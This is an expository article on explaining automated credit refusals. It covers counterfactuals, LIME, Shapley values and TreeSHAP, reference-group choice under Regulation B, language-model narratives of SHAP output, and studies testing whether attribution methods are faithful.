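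Advising some people not to try can prevent a lot of wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, recommending action to everyone eligible raised average effort from 0.148 to 0.223, but the share who succeeded rose only from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent. Someone must then decide who should not try. On another set of income data, where Jabbari had not required the program to treat men and women equally, it recommended action to 83.9 per cent of the eligible men and 66.7 per cent of the eligible women. It raised the success rate of refused men by about 23 percentage points and that of refused women by about 11.

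These simulations assume that everyone follows the advice. When only half did on the German credit data, average effort halved, but the success rate fell by a third, from 31.2 to 20.9 per cent, because those who acted had fewer competitors.

### What the advice gives away

Precise advice also reveals the model. The applicant can work out from "income 42" and "debt 6" that 12 thousand of income counts as much as 6 thousand of debt. If a second refused applicant, with an income of 30 and no missed payments, is told that a debt of 14 would be enough, the two can combine their answers to calculate the lender's whole rule, apart from the scale of the scores. A neural network would take far more answers to copy, and the copy would be approximate. Competitors could use such a copy, as could people looking for the easiest input to fake.

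Counterfactuals can also expose other customers. The search method FACE returns a real person's record unless the lender disguises it. Other methods don't copy records, but their answers still depend on the cases the model learned from, so a large collection of answers may reveal information about the people in those cases.

A lender can limit these risks by giving fewer counterfactuals or less exact ones. Rounding the income up from 42 to 45 thousand would hide the exact boundary and add a small safety margin, but the applicant would have to earn 3 thousand more.

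## Adding a module that ranks the reasons: LIME and Shapley values

A counterfactual can leave out a principal reason, so a US lender also needs a way to rank the inputs. It can rank them by hand for the loan formula, but it needs an explanation module for a neural network or a model made of hundreds of decision trees. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

### LIME: a simple formula that holds near one case

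Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that even a complicated model may behave much like a linear formula when its inputs change only a little. The program works in five steps:

1. It alters the input at random, many times. With a text it deletes words, with a photograph it greys out patches, and with a loan application it can change the figures.
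2. It runs the model on each altered input and records the output.
3. It weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user sets. A result at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few of the inputs.
5. It reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

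In the loan example, the applicant's score is −0.6. Raising the income to 32 gives −0.5, cutting the debt to 10 gives −0.4, and removing the missed payment gives 0.2. The only linear formula that fits all four results has coefficients of 0.05, −0.10 and −0.8, which are the lender's weights. The width makes no difference here, because the lender's formula is linear everywhere.

With most learned models, the width of the range does matter. Suppose income stopped raising the score above 35 thousand. Comparing incomes of 28 and 32 thousand would give a coefficient of 0.05, but comparing 20 and 60 thousand would give about 0.02, because the score rises over only the first 15 of those 40 thousand. Both coefficients describe the same model, and nothing in the model determines which range is right.

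The user also chooses how many altered inputs to generate, how to measure distance, how many inputs the explanation may name, and what counts as an input, such as a single word or a whole sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining an image network took about ten minutes. Because the alterations are random, a second run can give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

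LIME can be useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues had a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that for one post the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

LIME is less suited to refusal letters. Its coefficients don't rank the reasons, because 0.8 is the effect of one missed payment and 0.05 is the effect of one thousand in income. To compare the reasons, the lender has to multiply each coefficient by how much the refused applicant differs from some other applicant on that feature. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the two applicants are very different, the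 formula may be badly wrong, because it holds only near the refused case.

### Shapley values: dividing a gap among the inputs

Shapley values divide the gap between two outputs among the model's inputs. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share the winnings of a game among players who cooperate, and it treats the inputs as the players.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a model that assigns a risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to all others. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. A patient with both symptoms is 60 above the average, and the task is to divide that 60 between the fever and the cough.

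Each symptom's share of the risk depends on which symptom is counted first. If the fever is counted first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, since half of feverish patients also cough. The cough then raises it from 40 to 80. In this order the fever gets 20 and the cough 40, and in the opposite order the figures swap. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so each symptom gets 30. When the researchers asked 34 people online to divide the 60 points, an equal split was the most common answer.

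The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are available, so the second bracket is how much the expected output changes when input i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one input, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

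*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) lists four demands, or axioms, that only this formula meets:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole gap.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any set of other inputs gets 0.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same contribution.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two models, an input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to each.

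Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They stressed a related property, consistency: if a model changes so that an input has more effect, the input's contribution must not fall. An older method for decision trees lacks this property because it considers inputs only in the order the tree checks them. In the medical example, the tree checks for fever first, so the cough's contribution is 40. If the model changes so that a cough adds a further 10 to the risk in every case, and the new tree checks for cough first, the older method lowers the cough's contribution to 25 even though the cough now has more effect, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

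These properties are attractive, but they may not be what a lender or a doctor wants. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. It drops the symmetry axiom so that the explanation can reflect which inputs cause others.

### Filling in the missing inputs

To find v(S), the module needs the model's output when some inputs are missing. Most models can't run on an application with blanks, so the module fills the blanks with other people's data and averages the outputs.

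Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with data from people who match the applicant on the inputs in S. Researchers call this the *conditional* version. In the *marginal* version, the module takes the missing values from everybody, on the assumption that the inputs are independent. With the further assumption that the model is linear, the module can insert the averages and run the model once.

The conditional and marginal versions can lead to quite different letters. Suppose a model scores applicants only on income, adding 0.05 per thousand, but the form also records their neighbourhood. Half the applicants live in a neighbourhood where everyone earns 30 thousand, and the rest live in one where everyone earns 50 thousand. An applicant who earns 30 thousand scores 0.5 below the average. The marginal version attributes all of this to income. The conditional version attributes −0.25 to income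 and −0.25 to the neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood alone predicts the score.

A US lender that gave "neighbourhood" as a reason would violate Regulation B, because its system never scored that factor. The marginal version avoids this, but it runs the model on people who earn 50 thousand in the poorer neighbourhood. No such people exist, so the model's output for them may mean little.

The conditional version is also harder to calculate, because the module usually has to estimate how the missing inputs vary among people who match the applicant (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that this version is very sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive results. It also sets out the mathematical basis for Baseline Shapley, which fills every blank from a single reference record,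 so the module only has to run the model and doesn't need to estimate how inputs vary together.

### Why TreeSHAP is fast

An exact calculation of Shapley values covers every combination of available and missing inputs. There are 8 combinations for three inputs and more than a million for twenty.

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which can be used with any model, is LIME with different weights. It weights each combination by how many inputs are available rather than by closeness. If s of the M inputs are available, the weight is (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten inputs, a combination with one or nine available has a weight of 0.1, while one with five has about 0.0014. With these weights, the coefficients of the fitted formula are the Shapley values. In practice the program tries only a sample of the combinations, so its results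 are approximate.

For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP is a shortcut that gives exact Shapley values. When a tree splits on an available input, the program follows the applicant's branch. When the input is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every combination of available inputs would take far too long, so TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of all combinations that would reach each point. It keeps separate totals for combinations of different sizes, because the Shapley weights depend on size. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results over all the trees.

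The calculation time is proportional to T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree, D the greatest depth of any tree and M the number of inputs. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs, one explanation took 0.08 seconds.

TreeSHAP can also fill in missing inputs from a reference dataset. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two modes give different attributions whenever inputs are correlated. A lender that says only that it uses TreeSHAP therefore hasn't specified how it fills in missing inputs.

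### The refused loan against two reference groups

The loan formula is linear, so we don't need these shortcuts to calculate its marginal Shapley values. Each input's Shapley value is its weight × (the applicant's value − the reference group's mean), as in the loan calculation at the start. The table compares the applicant with two reference groups, everyone who applied and those who scored just above the cut-off.

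| Input | Applicant | Mean, all applicants | Contribution | Mean, just above the cut-off | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −0.5 | 34 | −0.2 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | −0.2 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −1.3 | | −0.9 |

The average score is 0.7 for all applicants and 0.3 for those just above the cut-off. The applicant's −0.6 is 1.3 below the first and 0.9 below the second, so both columns add up correctly. (Lundberg and Lee print the formula's constant, here −0.1, as the starting point for linear models. Adding −1.3 to that would give −1.4, so the starting point has to be the average score.)

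Missed payments lead in the first comparison. Debt leads in the second, because many people who only just qualified had also missed a payment but owed much less than the applicant. Neither ranking is a mistake. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traces the differences between existing Shapley methods to their different reference groups, and argues that the person who wants the explanation should deliberately choose a group that fits their question.

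The choice of comparison group can matter more than errors in the model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, so they knew the true risk formula. They trained a model made of many decision trees and compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. When they switched from picking the 50 at random to picking those the trees treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason for the decline changed for 32 per cent of declined applicants. When they kept the same 50 people but replaced the model with the true formula, it changed for only about 7 per cent.

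One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a payment at least 90 days late) and was using 53 per cent of the limit on revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. One contribution can exceed the gap because others offset it. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late at some point, but they used 27 per cent of their limits on average. Compared with them, delinquency's contribution fell to 0.61 and revolving credit contributed the most, at 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was so large, so it isn't typical.

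### From contributions to principal reasons

A lender has to group the inputs, choose a reference group, shorten the list of reasons and put the remaining ones into words, and each step can change what the applicant reads.

Grouping comes first because many inputs describe the same thing. For example, any two of revolving balance, limit and percentage used determine the third. Sudjianto and Burakov replace all three together, because changing one alone would create a record that nobody could have. They also warn that the separate contributions don't generally add up to the group's contribution. Suppose a high balance, a low limit and a recent late payment lower the score by 6, but only when all three occur together. Treated separately, each gets −2, so the balance and limit add up to −4. If the module treats the balance and limit as one group, that group and the late payment get −3 each.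 A lender that has only TreeSHAP's figures for single inputs therefore can't simply add them up to get a group's contribution.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, describes two reference groups that a lender can use. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. For the loan formula, these two comparisons produce exactly the two columns of contributions in the table, so the lender can use either ranking under the commentary.

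In a network, individual factors have no scores to compare with an average. Shapley values can supply such scores, but the commentary does not specify what the results would have to resemble, or how closely.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favour a reference applicant close to the passing mark. The letter explains a refusal, so it should show people where they fell short of qualifying, and an applicant far above the mark is a poor guide to that.

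Nair and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, reported in 2022 that lenders commonly compared applicants instead with a reference at or near the maximum of each input. They thought a percentile such as the median was more reasonable. In the loan formula, a reference with the most favourable value of each input might have an income of 150 thousand, no debt and no missed payments. The applicant's contributions would then be −6.0 for income, −1.2 for debt and −0.8 for the missed payment. Nearly everyone would be told that income counted most, even the other applicant from earlier, who earned 50 thousand and had missed three payments (−5.0 for income, against −2.4 for the missed payments).

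The lender then sorts the contributions, drops any that helped the applicant, and shortens the list. It must not remove a principal reason, but the commentary sets no numerical threshold for one. Because there are only three inputs, the loan letter can name them all. If the lender named only two, it would choose missed payments and income using the first method. Using the second, it would choose debt first, with missed payments and income tied for second place.

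Shanklin and colleagues show how listing only the top reasons can hide a correctable error. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter that lists the top two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If that figure is wrong, nothing in the letter would lead the applicant to check it.

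Ranking inputs by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule is better.

Finally, someone has to write a phrase for each group. A large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the letter should mention a high balance, a low limit or the percentage used. The phrase can be short but must be accurate, which rules out "debt too high for your income" in the loan example.

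The best-documented procedure for choosing reasons is still the one Nair and colleagues proposed. It groups related inputs, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference, and reports the largest contributions. Their worked example used a favourable reference at the 75th percentile of each input. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the method, which shows that the bank took it seriously but doesn't establish that the bank uses it to write its letters. Shanklin and colleagues found that other proposed tools came with less detail about how they work, so outsiders know little about how most lenders choose reasons.

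### Language models that turn the table into prose

Most people find a table of contributions hard to read, and several systems from 2026 have a language model rewrite it as prose. Unlike a self-explanation, this text describes another model's attributions, so a program can check it against the table.

*NEURON* (2026), a system for clinicians, turns SHAP output into written narratives. On criteria meant to reflect what people need from an explanation, the narratives scored 0.807 overall, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. On helping readers make sense of the prediction, the narratives scored 0.793 and the raw output 0.270. The narratives covered 94.2 per cent of the total size of the SHAP contributions, so they left out relatively little. But coverage doesn't measure accuracy, and a narrative can mention every important input and still describe some of them wrongly.

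*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured such mistakes for several language models and datasets. It checked whether each narrative gave the right value for an input, the right sign (whether the input helped or hurt) and the right rank. Every model stated at least 90 per cent of the values correctly on every dataset. The models got signs and ranks wrong more often. For Mistral Large, sign accuracy ranged from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent across datasets, and rank accuracy from 72.3 to 85.0 per cent.

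In the loan example, the explanation "your debt of 12 thousand counted most against you" gives the right amount of debt and the right direction of its effect, but the wrong rank if the lender compared the applicant with everyone. Someone who checked only the figures would miss this error.

Many of the sign errors came from common-sense assumptions. In a set of German credit records, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, according to SHAP. All three seem like they should count against the applicant, and misreadings of them made up 43 per cent of the sign errors on that dataset. A loan officer reading the narrative would probably make the same assumption and miss the error. These odd results are also the ones a developer most needs to see, because they may point to a fault in the model or the data.

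The errors depended on particular input values, which some social groups have more often than others. The study found 19 differences in accuracy between groups, none of them in the narratives by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which mostly handled those values correctly. A lender that picks a smaller model to save money may therefore give some groups less accurate explanations than others.

Developers have tried to catch the mistakes before anyone reads them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the narrative and another extracts each input's rank, sign and value from it. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for revision. When a narrative contains several errors, the feedback can become long and repetitive. The second model can also make mistakes in the extraction.

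*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) applies a stricter arithmetic check. The starting value, the contributions in the text and a remainder must add up to the stated estimate, and every number in the text must come from the attribution. A narrative of the loan refusal would have to start at 0.7, subtract 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and end at −0.6.

Checking the arithmetic won't reveal a false claim that contains no number. "The missed payment suggests that you have trouble managing money" would pass this check, although neither the formula nor the table contains anything about managing money. A lender can avoid this by using fixed phrases for its reasons.

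## Checking the ranked reasons, and when to use a simpler model instead

A refusal letter can match its attribution table exactly and still mislead the applicant, because the table may be wrong about the model. Nobody can look up the correct table for a large network, so a lender has to test the module indirectly, most easily by running it again.

### Running the module again

The random samples in LIME and Kernel SHAP can make two runs disagree, but taking more samples usually solves this. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gradually increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing. They settled on 3,000 samples for both methods on German credit records, which have 20 inputs, while 500 were enough for a network that sorts news articles. The COMPAS criminal records have only seven inputs, so Kernel SHAP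 could try all 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

Reasons that survive this test may still change when the lender retrains the model. Suppose the application form also records monthly debt repayments, which closely follow total debt. One training run may put most of the weight on debt and the next may put it on repayments, even though the two models are equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same for both, and put one of these inputs above the other. A ranking that always puts debt above repayments is wrong about the second model, and the reverse order is wrong about the first.

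The same work gives a basic formula for how unevenly boosted trees can split attribution between two inputs with a correlation of ρ. One input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, which is about five times as much at a correlation of 0.9. In a lasso regression, a linear model trained to drop redundant inputs, one input gets all of it. The same work proposes averaging the attributions of many retrained models and no longer ranking near-duplicate inputs against each other. A letter could then give "debt" as one reason covering both inputs. But the average describes the whole set of models, so a lender bound by Regulation B would presumably have to make its decisions with the whole set.

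### Comparing methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. To compare methods, they looked at whether each gave the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. They seldom compared the sizes of the contributions, which mean different things in different methods.

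The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The table shows four of them for the previous section's two rankings of the refused applicant's reasons. Comparing the applicant with all applicants ranked missed payments first, then income, then debt. Comparing the applicant with the most favourable value of each input ranked income first, then debt, then missed payments.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the two rankings |
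|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two inputs that both rankings name | 0.5 (only income) |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top two that both name in the same position | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs that both put in the same order | 0.33 (income above debt) |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −0.5 |

They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On the news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked large patches of each picture, had a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation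 of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Gradient methods can rank the loan formula's inputs by their weights, or slopes, which puts debt above income. Contributions measured against all applicants put income above debt, and both orders are correct. On the COMPAS and German data, the two methods that report slopes agreed strongly with each other, and so did two that multiply slopes by the inputs' values. Pairs with one method of each kind disagreed strongly. A lender should therefore check that two methods measure the same thing before worrying about a mismatch.

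People have no reliable way to settle the remaining disagreements. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations differed, participants who were offered Kernel SHAP chose it about two-thirds of the time. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline finding that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do is therefore based on 12 people. Still, choosing by intuition is worrying because it favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

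*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. The lender would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong.

### Changing the inputs that the module named

If a module has found the real reasons for an output, changing them should change the output. The most relevant test for lenders is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), produced with FinRegLab, an American non-profit. It compared commercial and free explanation tools on models trained on real credit records to predict credit card default. Two of the models were complex, a set of boosted trees and a neural network, each with 652 inputs. A simpler logistic regression used 44. The researchers took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10 per cent, treated them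 as refused, and had each tool name four reasons for each refusal.

They tested the reasons in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse this neighbour too. Then they moved each of the four inputs in a favourable direction and ran the model again. The table gives average results, with four randomly chosen inputs for comparison. The SHAP rows cover the tools that listed only inputs that counted against the applicant.

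| Model and method | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted default risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

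On the complex models, LIME was barely better than picking reasons at random, and changing the inputs it named slightly raised the predicted risk on average. On the logistic regression, changing the inputs LIME named moved the prediction more than changing those SHAP named, perhaps because a linear approximation suits that model. Tools that ranked SHAP values by size alone, regardless of whether an input had helped or hurt the applicant, also did worse on the complex models. Such a ranking can list points in the applicant's favour as reasons for refusal.

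Even with the best tool, changing the four inputs it picked led to approval for only 15 per cent of the people the complex models had refused. This doesn't prove that the reasons were wrong, because some applicants were far from the threshold, and when a model spreads its weight over hundreds of related inputs, changing any four has little effect. But a letter with four reasons leaves out much of what such a model used.

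The tools that did best still gave different reasons. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of these SHAP tools had on average only 1.8 of their four listed inputs in common. Grouping inputs by the kind of information, such as severe delinquency, raised this to 2.25. Two lenders using the same model but different SHAP tools could therefore refuse the same person and send letters that share only about half their reasons, and the letters could both pass the tests above.

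Blattner and Spiess did not know the true reasons, so they could show only that some tools were better than others or better than chance. They also had to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so nobody could turn the results into actual letters.

### Testing on a model whose reasons are known

A developer who has no correct explanation to compare against can build a test case where the right answer is known in advance. One way is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the network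 on images with shuffled labels, which left no real relationship between image and label for it to learn.

Any sound method passes the check easily on the loan formula, because the contributions come from the weights and change with them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found popular methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map may trace a bird's outline clearly but give a developer no information about the network.

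*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the earlier finding against guided backpropagation. The researchers made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right one, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random network. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on the data, and a lender should run it on records like its own. Simulated applicants with a known risk formula, like those Sudjianto and Burakov used, would work.

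In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) got their known answers by running the models many times. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. For each of 20 cases per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted two things: whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

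SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

This result and the FinRegLab study, where SHAP beat LIME on complex models, seem to conflict because the two studies tested SHAP on different tasks. Blattner and Spiess wanted to find four important inputs among hundreds, and comparing the applicant with other borrowers can help with that. Bilodeau and colleagues wanted the effect of a small change in one given input, and SHAP's reference group may be very unlike the applicant. The same SHAP table could therefore be adequate for writing a refusal letter but a poor basis for advice.

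People can also deliberately manipulate post hoc explanations, so an auditor should repeat these checks instead of accepting the lender's results.

### Why SHAP can fail to predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the failure applies to every method that meets two conditions, completeness and linearity, so it is not a fault of particular software. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, which requires the contributions to add up to the whole gap. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

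The proof also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, that part of the reference group lies outside the small range being asked about, and that the model can take a wide variety of simple shapes, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, for any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some possible model has both.

For example, suppose income is the only input, the applicant earns 30 thousand, and everyone in the reference group earns 50 thousand.

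| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 34 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Both models score the applicant 0.5 below the reference group, so income's contribution is −0.5 in both. Earning 4 thousand more helps under model A and hurts under model B. An applicant who sees only the −0.5 cannot tell which model the lender uses. In general, no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing for every model they might describe.

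The theorem also shows that a contribution of 0 doesn't establish that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values near 0 to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce a model as perverse as model B. A lender can rule out model B by forcing the score never to fall as income rises. That still permits a model whose score stays flat from 30 to 34 thousand and climbs later, where a small raise would achieve nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of curves and found that, on average across the family, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on ordinary trained networks, the results were little better than guessing.

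Attributions are still reliable for a linear model like the loan formula, and the gradient is enough to predict the effect of a very small change in any smooth model. Shapley values also still do what they were designed to do, which is to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. A lender can use them in a letter to show where an applicant fell below the average approved borrower. That doesn't show what effect a raise would have, though many applicants will probably assume it does.

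For everything else, the lender can test a change by running the model on it. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, on a common scale, and the lender wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5 per cent ever moves the output by more than 1 per cent. With one input, five random trials would detect such a movement about 92 per cent of the time. With ten inputs changing together, a similar success rate takes roughly 20,000 trials. That is still practical for a model that runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

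### Large contributions that did not decide the case

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han make a different criticism of attributions in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020). They distinguish explaining a model's prediction from explaining the decision a system makes with it, because an input may have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision. According to a summary by HKUST, Fernández-Loría's university in Hong Kong, they define an explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when the whole set is changed, but not when only part of it is.

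Under the loan formula, for example, a new applicant with an income of 22, a debt of 4 and two missed payments scores −0.1 + 1.1 − 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.0. The reference group is the one from the first section, with no missed payments, an average income of 40 and an average debt of 8.

| Input | Contribution | Score if only this input took the reference group's value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.9 | −0.1 | Refused |
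| Debt | +0.4 | −1.4 | Refused |
| Missed payments | −1.6 | 0.6 | Approved |

Income has a large contribution, but an average income would not have got this applicant the loan. Changing both income and debt would not have been enough either, since the score would have been −0.5. By the two tests, only the missed payments explain the refusal.

Defenders of attributions can reply that the table has a different purpose, which is to show what lowered the score, and income certainly did. Regulation B's commentary accepts comparisons of this kind, so a US lender would probably have to name income in the letter. The counterfactual answer also depends on which comparison is chosen. With an income of 42 instead of 40, this applicant would have scored 0 and got the loan, and income would then count as an explanation too.

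The distinction matters most when the decision involves more than the score. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the attributions for the score may not include bankruptcy. Running the lender's whole decision process without the bankruptcy would reveal the rule, provided the score was good enough for approval.

Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find each refused applicant a route to approval within a year. Some companies began with the inputs that had the largest SHAP values. For the complex models, approval often required changing many inputs, or making much larger changes than people usually manage in a year.

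Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, suggest giving people both ranked reasons and a counterfactual. In their example, cholesterol contributes most to a model's prediction of heart attack risk. A patient who sees only this may think that lowering cholesterol is enough. The nearest counterfactual is lower blood pressure and more frequent exercise, which on its own may suggest that cholesterol hardly matters. Showing both explanations corrects these likely misreadings. Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested the idea on users.

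### Using a readable model instead

People need to do all this checking only because the model is opaque. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can read and that explaining opaque ones perpetuates bad practice. People can inspect a readable model directly, while a post hoc explanation only approximates an opaque one.

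*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that developers should have to justify using an opaque model. Researchers developed machine learning largely for low-stakes uses such as online advertising, where single errors do little harm. For high-stakes decisions, the paper advises always aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and it suggests that opaque models may never be necessary. It also criticizes most developers for never trying to build a readable one.

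The evidence on accuracy in credit scoring is mixed. On the German credit records, Krishna and colleagues' logistic regression classified 74 per cent of people correctly, against 75 per cent for a random forest, 70 for a neural network and 69 for boosted trees. A test on 200 people is too small to rank models with scores this close, but the results give no reason to prefer the opaque models.

In the much larger FinRegLab data, the opaque models were clearly better at predicting default. Blattner and Spiess measured the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. It was 82.0 per cent for the logistic regression, 86.0 for the neural network and 87.1 for the boosted trees. A lender that chose the logistic regression would refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more people who would default.

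That comparison is somewhat unfair to readable models. The logistic regression had 44 inputs against 652, and the researchers did little of the manual work that a good readable model needs. One participating company built a model with 20 inputs, using its own method designed to be easier to interpret. The study does not match scores to companies, but the worst of the six company models reached 84.4 per cent. The 20-input model therefore closed at least 2.4 points of the 5.1-point gap between the logistic regression and the boosted trees. Outsiders can't judge how readable it was because the method is proprietary.

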